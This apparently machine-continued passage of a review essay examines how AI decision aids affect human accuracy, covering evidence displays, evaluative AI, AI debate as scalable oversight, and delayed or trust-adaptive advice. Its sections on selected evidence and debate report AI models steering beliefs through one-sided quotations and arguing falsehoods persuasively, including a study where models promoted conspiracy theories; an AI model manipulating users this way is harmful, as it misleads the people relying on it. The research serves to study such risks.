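Information alone did less well in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, a trauma-care experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues. They asked 35 clinicians to decide whether seriously injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The 12 simulated cases were based on real patients. In each, a narrator reported the injuries, vital signs and examination findings for about 90 seconds, and the clinicians then had 30 more seconds to answer.

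Clinicians had no AI display in three of the cases. In another three, a display collected the findings as the narrator reported them, marked the abnormal ones and showed whether vital signs were getting worse. In the remaining six, the same display added risk estimates and recommendations at the end. The researchers arranged for 75% of the recommendations to be right.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
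|---|---|---|
| Information and recommendation, against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information only, against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendation, against information only | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Without AI, clinicians were right about 55% of the time. The odds ratio of 1.80 for information with a recommendation would raise that to 69%, and the 1.26 for information alone would raise it to 61%. But the interval for information alone runs from 49% to 71%, so the information could have made decisions somewhat worse or much better. The experiment also does not establish that adding the recommendation helped, because the two displays did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.15).

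The timing of the answers is another reason to doubt the recommendation's apparent advantage. Clinicians settled most of their answers before the narrator had finished, and so before any recommendation appeared. These early answers were right 64% of the time in cases that ended with a recommendation and 55% of the time in cases with information only, although the two displays were identical up to that point. Clinicians saw a correct recommendation in 203 decisions, but then changed a wrong answer to a right one in only 15 of them. Part of the apparent advantage may therefore be due to chance or to differences between the cases.

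Even if the advantage is real, it doesn't contradict the fact-checking result. The trauma display mostly repeated what the clinicians had just heard, whereas the fact-checkers saw quotations they might not have found themselves. Following the AI was also more useful in the trauma study, where its recommendations were right far more often than unaided clinicians were. The fact-checking AI was less accurate on the doubtful sentences than the people it advised.

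### Whether people read the evidence

Evidence can help only if people look at it, and many chatbots offer it as links that people have to open. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Every participant saw an AI's verdict, sometimes with an explanation, three links to sources, or both.

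The sources helped even though participants opened one in only 22% to 28% of the cases that included sources, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any.

| Display | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Verdict and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Verdict and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Verdict, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

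Adding sources to the bare verdict raised both *R* and *W*, so by these figures it helps however accurate the AI is. Adding an explanation as well removed most of the gain when the verdict was wrong. The scores in the last column are low partly because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that most people in a pilot had answered incorrectly.

People were right 60.1% of the time when they opened a source and 49.2% of the time when they had sources but opened none. They also spent about twice as long on a question when they opened a source. People chose whether to open one, so the difference in accuracy may be partly because more careful people were more likely to open sources.

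Warren and colleagues found much more interest in evidence. Participants could open two documents for each claim without leaving the page. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Participants said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, the AI's explanation in 52% and its verdict in 41%.

The evidence took fewer steps to reach, which probably explains much of the difference, though the option to "do more research" may also have prompted people to check. The lesson for designers is to show the relevant quotation on the screen instead of linking to another site.

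People seem to read fewer documents when they get a written explanation. In the group without an explanation, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with one. Some people may have treated the explanation as a summary that made the documents unnecessary. The experiment didn't measure how well people decide from evidence alone, because every group also saw the AI's verdict.

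### When choosing the evidence amounts to advice

A display without a verdict can still sway people, because the AI chooses what they read. Suppose five equally reliable pages discuss a claim, three supporting it and two contradicting it. A reader starts at even odds, doubles them for each supporting page and halves them for each contradicting page. Someone who reads all five pages ends at 2 × 2 × 2 × ½ × ½ = 2 to 1, or 67% sure that the claim is true. Someone who sees only the three supporting pages ends at 8 to 1, or 89% sure. Even if those three pages are genuine and accurate, showing only them pushes the reader towards "true" about as firmly as a verdict could.

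It may also be harder to notice. Clinicians in the trauma experiment often worried about relying too much on recommendations, but they generally regarded the collected information as objective, and few had concerns about it. One surgical resident pointed out that the information could emphasise the wrong finding. Mastrianni and colleagues conclude that information displays need to prompt people to question them, for example by listing what is missing.

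People tend to test a guess with examples that fit it, and this habit makes one-sided evidence especially convincing. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a paper on AI that reinforces its users' beliefs, describes a classic experiment by Wason in which people tried to discover a rule about sequences of numbers. The rule was that the numbers increase. Someone who suspected a narrower rule, such as even numbers going up by two, would test sequences that fitted it. Every test succeeded and seemed to confirm the narrower rule, but the sequences also fitted the real one. Quotations that all fit a reader's first guess could mislead in the same way.

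The fact-checking data show that selected evidence doesn't always work like a verdict. When the AI was right, unaided people disagreed with it on 28.7% of sentences. Evidence lowered that by 8 percentage points, which is 28% of the disagreements. If the quotations had simply persuaded people to side with the AI, people should also have given up about 28% of their correct answers when it was wrong, lowering their accuracy on those sentences from 61.5% to about 44%. Their actual accuracy with evidence was 64.0%, and the margin of error is much too small to explain the difference. At least in this experiment, people were using the quotations to tell true sentences from false ones.

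Kim and colleagues provide a second piece of evidence. They got sources for the wrong verdicts by asking an AI search engine why the wrong answer was correct. The pages it returned still tended to contain accurate information, and people who saw the links rejected wrong verdicts more often. Searching for support for a claim can apparently turn up facts that refute it, at least on questions that a reference page can answer.

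But neither AI selected evidence to persuade people. Jain and colleagues had trained theirs to look for material on both sides of a claim, and Kim and colleagues picked three sources at random from those the search engine returned. An AI that chose quotations to support a conclusion could have a very different effect. The single facts that Gajos and Mamykina showed come close to this kind of selection. A person who has to choose the fattier meal and reads that avocados are a significant source of fat can easily guess which meal the AI would recommend. That did no harm in their experiment, since the facts always pointed to the right meal.

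One experiment provides indirect evidence of how a one-sided AI can change people's beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a language model that argued for or against it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people rated the model that argued for the conspiracy as more informative. But the researchers had allowed the models to lie, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model could change beliefs by carefully selecting true statements.

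Warren and colleagues warn that quotations picked to support one side, or taken out of context, could be highly persuasive. Their participants seemed fairly alert to this risk, but they had only two documents to read per claim, and longer material would be harder to check. Some also took statistics as a sign of a respectable source, even though the researchers had removed all source names. An AI that picked the quotations with the most numbers might therefore seem more credible than it should.

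Evidence can mislead by omission even when nobody intends it. For about a fifth of the claims that Si and colleagues tested, the retrieved passages lacked at least one sentence needed to check the claim, and nothing in the passages showed that something was missing. People judged those claims much less accurately.

None of these experiments deliberately varied the selection of evidence. A direct test would show two groups genuine quotations about the same claims, balanced for one group and one-sided for the other, and measure how often each group reaches the wrong answer. Researchers could also tell some participants how the AI chose the quotations, to see whether those participants discount them.

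One possible way to avoid the problem is to show everything the AI found. Jain and colleagues came close to testing this with the group that saw only search results. That group took the longest of all, and its accuracy of 68.7% was barely above that of people working alone. The AI's selection of quotations may therefore both make evidence useful and make it possible to steer people with it.

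## Showing the case for and against each answer

A person who reads quotations without a verdict has to work out which answer each quotation supports. A decision aid can do this sorting by listing the points for and against every possible answer, still without saying which answer the AI favours. Researchers have tried this with one AI that lists the pros and cons, and with two AIs that argue for opposite answers while a person decides between them.

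### Miller's case for withholding the recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, imagines two friends, Bluster and Prudence, with equally good judgement. Bluster always announces a decision and then justifies it. Prudence asks what the person seeking advice has in mind and offers evidence for and against it. When Miller described them in a talk, only three of more than 100 listeners preferred Bluster.

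Miller wants decision aids to work like Prudence and calls this "evaluative AI". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who decide well think of a few likely answers and look for evidence for and against each.
2. A recommendation fixes attention on one answer, and its explanation mostly argues for that answer.
3. People then have to judge the AI's reasoning as well as the case itself, and the explanation does little to help with the case.
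4. Many people barely engage with explanations, so they end up following the recommendation blindly or ignoring it.
5. If people instead get evidence on whichever answer they are considering, they have no recommendation to fixate on and will use the evidence.

Miller supports the first step with Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about all of them did little better. Those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it did best. This is a good reason to show counter-evidence, but a weaker one to withhold the recommendation, because people could test the AI's conclusion in the same way.

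The fifth step is the least certain. Miller concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that the format probably takes more effort. Miller therefore intends it for important decisions that people make rarely and have time to think about. The step also depends on people being able to weigh the evidence about as well as the AI can.

### One diagnosis in this format

Miller sketches a screen for diagnosing a skin lesion. The aid highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as reasonably likely: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis. A doctor who suspects basal cell carcinoma selects it and sees four points in favour (the lesion's colour, its location on the back, scarring and occasional bleeding) and three against (its asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour). The doctor can do the same for the other two. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024)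 presents a working tool of this kind for skin cancer images.

The list doesn't show how much each point matters. One way to measure that is the weight of evidence, which compares how common a sign is under one diagnosis with how common it is under the others:

weight of evidence = log [P(sign | diagnosis) ÷ P(sign | other diagnoses)]

A positive weight supports the diagnosis and a negative one counts against it. The logarithm allows the weights to be added, but the example is easier to follow with the ratios themselves, which multiply. These are invented:

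| Sign | How common in basal cell carcinoma, compared with the other two |
|---|---|
| Occasional bleeding | 3 times |
| Scarring | 2 times |
| Colour | 2 times |
| Location on the back | 1.5 times |
| Itching | 1/2 |
| Asymmetric shape | 1/3 |
| Recent change of colour | 1/4 |

If the three diagnoses start out equally likely, the odds of basal cell carcinoma are 1 to 2. The seven ratios multiply to 0.75, so the odds fall to 0.75 to 2, a probability of 27%. (This assumes that the signs are independent of each other once the diagnosis is known.) At least one of the other two diagnoses must be more likely, even though basal cell carcinoma has four points for it and only three against.

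A doctor who counts the points would therefore get this wrong. If the screen also shows the weights for every diagnosis, the doctor can avoid the mistake but can also work out which diagnosis the AI rates most likely, so the aid no longer really withholds its verdict.

### Two tests with different results

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) showed people the weights. They asked 302 people for the probability that each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, and chose the houses so that their AI was right on six of them. They scored these probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the truth (1 if the house was in that price range, 0 if not), so lower is better.

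| What people saw | Brier score | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and the evidence on it | 0.29 | 82% | 74% |
| The same evidence, prediction hidden | 0.30 | 59% | 54% |
| Evidence on all three prices, no prediction | 0.27 | 76% | 53% |

People scored best when they saw evidence on all three prices, and they took no longer. They did badly when they saw only the evidence on the predicted price and the prediction itself was hidden, probably because they couldn't tell which price the evidence was about.

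The AI's low accuracy helped the winning format. Compared with the prediction, it lowered agreement with the AI by 7 points when the AI was right and by 21 points when it was wrong. If everyone who avoided a wrong prediction had then picked the right price, the two formats would produce equally many correct choices with an AI that is right about 76% of the time. If only half of them did, that break-even accuracy would be about 61%. With an AI more accurate than the break-even level, the ordinary prediction would lead to more correct choices.

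People could also see which price had the most evidence behind it, and this sometimes misled them. For one house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price, and Le and colleagues report that every participant chose it, although the right answer was high.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, followed Miller's idea that people should control what they see more closely. In the experiment, 375 participants in Germany each judged four people. For each person, they read 20 facts, such as age, education and working hours, and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median. Participants earned a fixed £3 plus up to £6 for accuracy. The evidence appeared as bar charts with a written summary. In the evaluative AI group, participants had to press one button to see the points in favour and another to see the points against.

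| What people saw | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| AI's probability | 0.173 | 41 |
| Pros and cons | 0.185 | 56 |
| AI's probability with pros and cons | 0.201 | 57 |
| Pros and cons on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, and the AI scored 0.178. The planned test found no significant difference in accuracy between the five groups (*p* = 0.154). But the gap between the evaluative AI group and the group that saw a bare probability is about three times its standard error, so the evaluative format may well have made people less accurate. The comparison favours the bare probability, though, because people could copy it straight into their answer, whereas they had to turn pros and cons into a percentage first.

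Kornowicz concludes that people engaged only superficially with the evidence. In the evaluative AI group, 63% opened both sides for every person they judged. Most people who opened the evidence looked at both sides within a few seconds, which doesn't suggest that they were forming a hypothesis and then testing it. When asked how they had decided, 92% of the people without AI mentioned at least one fact about the person they were judging, compared with 55% of the evaluative AI group. In the other groups with AI, 51% to 66% did, so any AI display seems to have drawn attention away from the facts. Some of the difference may only be because people with AI had something else to write about.

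The buttons may explain part of the conflict between the two experiments. Le and colleagues put all the evidence on the screen from the start, and in Kornowicz's experiment, the group that saw the pros and cons automatically did better than the group that had to ask for them. Miller strongly emphasises the user's control over what to explore, but the favourable test gave users little of that control.

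In a later test, the word-theme experiment by Benk and Miller, people were no more accurate when they explored evidence without a verdict, so the question remains open. Theoretical work on the proposal continues. *A Beautiful Mind* (Koon, 2025) adopts it as part of a wider plan for tools that leave the conclusion to the user. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes building it on formal models of argument, in which several AIs could contribute competing cases.

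### Debate before a human judge

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed a more combative version for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. A judge who can't spot a false claim might still recognise the flaw once the opposing AI points it out, so the honest side should have an advantage.

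Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science-fiction stories that the judges weren't allowed to read. The AIs could read the stories and quote from them, and a program marked each quotation that appeared in the text. After three rounds of debate, human judges picked the right one of two answers 88% of the time, compared with 78% when a single AI argued for one answer and took their questions, and 60% when they had only the question.

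That single AI, which researchers call a consultant, had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Few designers would deploy such an adviser. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call it a weak baseline for this reason. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that, in earlier experiments with human judges, many errors happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

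Kenton and colleagues ran debates on nine kinds of question, with weaker language models standing in for human judges. On all nine, judges did better with debate than with a single consultant assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see, though giving the judge the text worked better. On questions without a hidden text, such as mathematics and logic, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone.

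### Newer debates with human judges

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, half of them with mainstream views on the disease and half sceptics. Debates between two copies of GPT-4o raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with similar gains in both groups. With a single AI consultant that was right about half the time, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Each session covered only one claim but took about 11 minutes.

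Their detailed results make it possible to estimate how a more reliable consultant would have done. Judges were right in 183 of the 218 sessions where the consultant argued for the truth (84%), and in 86 of the 230 where it argued for a falsehood (37%). With these values as *R* and *W*, a consultant that is right a share *p* of the time gives an accuracy of

0.84*p* + 0.37(1 − *p*)

This equals debate's 70.1% when *p* is about 0.70. On these figures, a single adviser is better than debate only if the AI is right more than about 70% of the time, assuming judges respond to a more reliable adviser in the same way.

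In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges chose between two statements about a little-known development in science or technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). They then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a consultant again produced no gain.

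The rise is less impressive than it looks, because random guessing would have brought this group back up to 50%. Judging from the percentages, the group had only about 92 people, so 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. But other participants, who read a debate before discussing it in a group, went from 52.0% to 63.0%, which makes it more likely that the debates contained something useful.

### When a debate changes nothing

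In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people who saw two AI outputs with arguments for opposite verdicts did about as well as people without AI, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong.

Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the display, but they took longer than people without AI, so they probably read at least some of it. The scores rule out the possibility that people found both sides equally convincing and picked one at random. Their accuracy would then have fallen towards 50%, from 71.3% on the sentences the AI got right and 61.5% on those it got wrong. More likely, the two arguments cancelled out and people relied on their own research.

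The lack of harm does not show that people were telling good arguments from bad ones, because accuracy should then have gone up. The display included search results and quotations for both sides, yet people did significantly worse with it than with the group's evidence display (*p* = 0.003). An AI may pick less informative quotations when it is defending an assigned answer than when it is trying to find out what is true.

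Si and colleagues found something similar when they showed people ChatGPT's arguments for and against a claim side by side. These people relied less on wrong answers than people who saw a one-sided explanation, but they were not significantly more accurate than people who read the retrieved passages.

### What equal space leaves out

The basic problem with all these displays is that they leave out information the AI usually has about which side is more likely to be right. On the claim that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, 95% of the fact-checking AI's valid runs gave the verdict "Accurate". A debate about that claim would still present one argument for each verdict. A reader who knows nothing about the subject would be right 95% of the time by following a calibrated AI with that confidence, but only half the time by choosing between two equally persuasive arguments.

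Defenders of debate can reply that the information isn't lost if the judge can check the arguments, because the wrong side will have to say something false or weak. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, for example, ChatGPT had to argue against the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. It wrote that Neptune has 14 moons, "contradicting the claim that it has more than 13", and a careful reader can see from this error which side is wrong.

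How often must judges find such a flaw? Suppose they find it in a share *s* of cases and guess in the rest. Their accuracy is then

*s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = (1 + *s*)/2

To match an AI that is right a share *p* of the time, they need *s* = 2*p* − 1. This means 20% of cases for an AI that is right 60% of the time, and 80% for one that is right 90% of the time. Giving both answers equal space therefore does the least harm when the AI is unsure. The fact-checking sentences were such cases, since the AI was right on only 60.5% of them, but the debate display still didn't help.

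By this formula, the judges of the story debates found the flaw in about 76% of cases, the judges of the COVID-19 claims in 40%, and those who read about little-known science in 15% to 26%. These estimates err on the high side because they count everything the judges already knew as an effect of the debate. The story judges had trained for the task and had quotations verified by a program. A single passage can often settle a question about a story. The other judges had much less to check the arguments against.

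True arguments don't seem to be much more persuasive than false ones on their own. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for a right or a wrong answer. True arguments had an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answer. Participants who never learned the correct answers gave in to an always-wrong chatbot 48% of the time and to an always-right one 38%. Participants had no opposing AI to point out errors, so this doesn't refute the case for debate, but it does mean that if debate leads people to the right answer, it will be mostly because of the opponent or the evidence.

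We can compare debate with a plain verdict in two of these experiments. A language model that could read the stories answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 88% for people with debates. On the little-known science, five of the models that Carro and colleagues used as weaker judges were right 85% to 93% of the time before they read any debate. People were right 58% to 63% of the time after reading arguments by a stronger model, so they would have been far more accurate if they had copied one of those five.

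Copying the AI's answer works only if the AI is trying to be right. Debate makes more sense when nobody knows how often that is, because the judge sees the same two cases whichever side the AI would have chosen. But when the AI is reliable, judges who see only the debate lose the accuracy they would have gained from its verdict.

Kenton and colleagues also tested a compromise in which one AI chooses which answer to defend and a second argues against it. Compared with judges who heard a single adviser that chose its own side, these judges did slightly worse when the first AI had chosen correctly and much better when it had chosen wrongly. As with other displays, there is a trade between *R* and *W*, so the objection is worth adding only if the AI is wrong often enough. The judges were language models, and the single adviser had convinced them equally often whether it was right or wrong.

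## Choosing when the advice appears

Most decision aids show their verdict, explanation or list of arguments together with the case. A designer can instead ask people for their own answer first, wait until they request help, or show advice only in some cases, such as when the person and the AI disagree. These changes are easy to make because the AI's output stays the same, and many researchers have hoped they would stop people from following wrong advice.

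### Two kinds of anchoring

The main argument for delaying the advice is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one considers. Someone who reads "malignant" before looking at a mole may search it for signs of cancer and give too little weight to their absence. With a delay, people can form their own opinion first and then compare it with the AI's.

But a person's own first answer can become an anchor. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, cite research showing that people find it hard to reverse a decision, partly because they look for evidence that supports it. The more confident they are, the less likely they are to switch. When Cohen and colleagues had people solve visual puzzles before seeing the AI's verdict, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%. A person with a 50% chance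 of switching would have a 37% chance if they were one point more confident.

For numerical estimates, researchers can measure the pull of each anchor with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

How far someone moves from their first estimate toward the AI's can be scored from 0, for ignoring the AI, to 1, for adopting its estimate. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology experts, the average was 0.51, so an expert who first said 40 and then saw the AI's 60 would typically end up at about 50. The study treats this as moderate anchoring on the AI, and found stronger anchoring under time pressure. Moving halfway toward the AI's estimate isn't necessarily a mistake, because the average of two independent estimates is often more accurate than either one.

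A delay should therefore reduce the AI's influence and increase that of the person's own answer. In the team-accuracy formula, *R* should fall and *W* should rise. Advice on request has another drawback, because it reaches only people who realise they need it.

### Forced reflection

The best-known test of these ideas, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), borrowed from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make doctors stop and think. The researchers showed 199 online workers photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from about ten options and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

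Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, with or without a note when the AI was unsure. Others used one of three designs meant to make them reflect. They had to click a button to see the suggestion, answer first and then update their answer, or wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient.

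| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection more than tripled accuracy on the meals the AI got wrong, but people still did much worse on those meals than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than simply waiting.

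Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it, but the evidence is mixed. People rated the forced designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they didn't find the task harder, and the small drops in trust and liking could be due to chance. The trade-off appears mainly in a correlation, in which participants who liked and trusted the aid more did worse when it was wrong. That could also mean that people who noticed the AI's errors came to like it less.

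When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy hard thinking improved from 2% to 11% on the full task, which included choosing the replacement. The others went from 3% to 6%, a change that could be due to chance. Both groups improved by a similar amount on the simpler task of picking the ingredient.

Making people do more of the work isn't always the best way to make them think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* used two tasks, finding shortest paths and correcting text, to test partial explanations, which leave people to fill in the rest. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations did better.

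### Answering first

Fogliato and colleagues tested the answer-first design on 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's output with the image, and eight saw it only after completing their own assessment.

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output changed their answer in only 5% of the cases where the two disagreed. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, those who answered first were right 94% of the time when the AI was right and 66% when it was wrong, compared with 96% and 62% for those who saw the AI's output immediately. With so few radiologists, the difference on the AI's errors could easily be due to chance. Answering first didn't take noticeably longer, but it had an unexpected drawback. When these radiologists saw a finding that the AI hadn't flagged, they wanted a colleague's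 opinion in 6% of cases, compared with 11% in the other group.

In a larger and more recent experiment, *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people to predict from grades and background data whether university students would graduate or drop out. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. People who answered before seeing the AI's predictions followed its wrong ones significantly more often than people who saw them immediately, the opposite of what we would expect if people anchored on the AI. The odds of following a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high, which would raise a 40% rate of overreliance to 51%.

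Overall agreement with the AI rose only slightly, so most of the extra agreement seems to have been on cases the AI got wrong. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's suggestion afterwards. But the result depends on four students, and participants received a fixed payment, so they had little reason to try hard.

### Advice on request or after a disagreement

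*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested more selective designs. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, as a border guard does with a passport. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict immediately on half the pairs and had to request it on the rest. They requested it only 27% of the time. With advice on request, their odds of deciding correctly were 13% lower when the AI was right and about 40% higher when it was wrong, though the increase could be due to chance. People were especially likely to follow advice they had asked for, including wrong advice, presumably because they asked when they were unsure.

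In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict but sometimes had to request a score for how similar the faces were. Those who asked for the score followed the AI less often, even when it was right. They probably asked because they already doubted the verdict, and the score didn't resolve the doubt.

In the third experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted them. Kokje and colleagues conclude from the three experiments that delayed and selective advice can reduce overreliance, but that people then also reject or miss more correct advice. None of the designs made people significantly more accurate overall than showing the advice immediately.

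The third experiment fits that conclusion less well than the first. The shares of errors that the team reports give the following values of *R* and *W*:

| | AI right (*R*) | AI wrong (*W*) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict shown with the faces | 94.0% | 71.7% | 92.3% |
| Verdict shown only after a disagreement | 95.7% | 62.4% | 93.2% |

The selective design did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and both differences were statistically significant. In about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, people's first answer contained the same mistake, so no advice appeared and nothing prompted them to reconsider. The selective design appears to reduce overreliance only if one leaves out these cases, a comparison Kokje and colleagues also report. But that removes many of the hardest pairs from the selective design's results and keeps them in the other design's.

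### Why the results differ

Delaying advice can only prevent harm that immediate advice would have done. In the meal experiment, that harm was large. When the AI was wrong, an immediate suggestion lowered people's accuracy from 49% to 8%. In the face experiment, a delay could prevent little harm, because when the AI was wrong, people's first answers were right 74% of the time, and people who saw its verdict immediately were right 72% of the time.

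The experiments also differed in how often people changed their first answers. When the AI disagreed with them, radiologists switched 5% of the time, people predicting students' results 35% and people matching faces 44%. The radiologists were experts who had just made 33 judgements about an image, so they were probably more confident in their answers and less willing to reconsider them. Laypeople who have made a quick guess may take a disagreement as a sign that they were wrong. Seeing the AI contradict their guess could then influence them more than seeing its verdict from the start.

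This explanation is a guess, because no experiment has varied people's commitment to their first answer while keeping the task the same. Earlier experiments with laypeople also had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which answering first slightly improved predictions and another in which it made no difference. In the mole study, the order affected how readily people deferred to the AI.

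### When a delay is worth having

The break-even rule for explanations also works for a delay, with the gain and the loss swapped. If a delay lowers *R* by *r* points and raises *W* by *w* points, it makes people more accurate overall when

*p* < *w*/(*r* + *w*)

In the meal experiment, the AI was right on 75% of the meals. With immediate suggestions, overall accuracy was 56% and accuracy on the AI's errors was 8%, so *R* was about 72%. The same calculation gives about 67% with forced reflection. The delay therefore lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was right and raised it by 19 when the AI was wrong. At those rates, a delay improves overall accuracy if the AI is right less than 19/24, or 79%, of the time. The AI in this experiment was close to that threshold, which is why overall accuracy barely changed.

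| Experiment | Change in *R* | Change in *W* | AI's accuracy | Delay helps if the AI's accuracy is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meals, forced reflection | −5 | +19 | 75% | below 79% |
| Dog X-rays, own answer first | −2 | +4 | 94% | below 67% |
| Faces, advice after a disagreement | +2 | −9 | 92.5% | above 85% |

These break-even points are rough, especially for the X-rays, but the formula shows why a delay that works as intended is hard to justify when the AI is very accurate. If the AI is right 95% of the time, each point lost on *R* cancels out 19 points gained on *W*. A delay could still be worthwhile if following the AI's errors does much more harm than rejecting its correct advice. Delayed advice may also come too late to be used. In the trauma experiment, clinicians had settled most of their answers before the recommendation appeared.

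As with explanations, a designer could use the AI's confidence to decide case by case when to show its advice, asking people for their own answer first only when that confidence is below the break-even point. Spillner and colleagues suggest such a design. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) estimated whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right on each case. Its three ways of using these estimates, one of which changed the order of the steps, reduced overreliance without increasing underreliance.

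### Adapting the advice to people's trust

A designer could also adapt to how much the person trusts the AI at that moment. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this in *Adjust for Trust* with laypeople answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered, saw a simulated AI's verdict and confidence, answered again, learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was right about 71% of the time, or 64% in a version that overstated its confidence.

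Doctors' trust in the AI after one problem predicted how they treated its advice on the next. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher. All of the doctors had given their own answer before seeing the AI's, so answering first doesn't remove the influence of trust.

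The adaptive aid added a supporting explanation when trust was 4 or lower and a counter-explanation when it was 9 or 10. The counter-explanation gave one or two reasons why the verdict might be wrong. For example, a user might read that bronchitis was the likely diagnosis but another condition was possible.

| | Supporting explanation at low trust | Counter-explanation at high trust |
|---|---|---|
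| Intended effect | underreliance down 13–31% | overreliance down 10–23% |
| Final accuracy | up 10–19% | up 8–20% |

The ranges cover both laypeople and doctors. Using the two kinds of explanation together combined their benefits. Showing either kind on every problem worked less well, and doctors became less accurate when they always saw supporting explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always see explanations see many misleading ones and so find them less credible.

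Making laypeople wait 10 seconds after seeing the verdict also reduced overreliance when their trust was high, but a 10-second message that the AI was thinking did not help when their trust was low. Adaptive explanations also helped when a small language model, Llama 3.1, replaced the simulated AI, raising laypeople's accuracy at moments of low or high trust from 58.4% to 67.8%.

The overall benefit is smaller than these figures, which cover only problems where trust was low or high and the person's first answer differed from the AI's. The comparison is also not fully random. An explanation on one problem can change a person's trust on the next, so the low-trust moments in the two groups may involve different kinds of people and problems. Each group also had only 20 doctors.

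The larger obstacle is measuring trust outside an experiment. Few people would rate their trust after every decision, and at work they often don't learn the correct answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the AI's recent record and similar data, but none of their five methods reliably identified moments of low or high trust.

High trust is sometimes justified. A person who rates their trust in an AI at 9 out of 10 has judged it well if the AI is right 95% of the time, and frequent counter-explanations would mostly cast doubt on correct advice. The aid should therefore compare people's trust with the AI's accuracy instead of using a fixed threshold.

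### Where to put a summary

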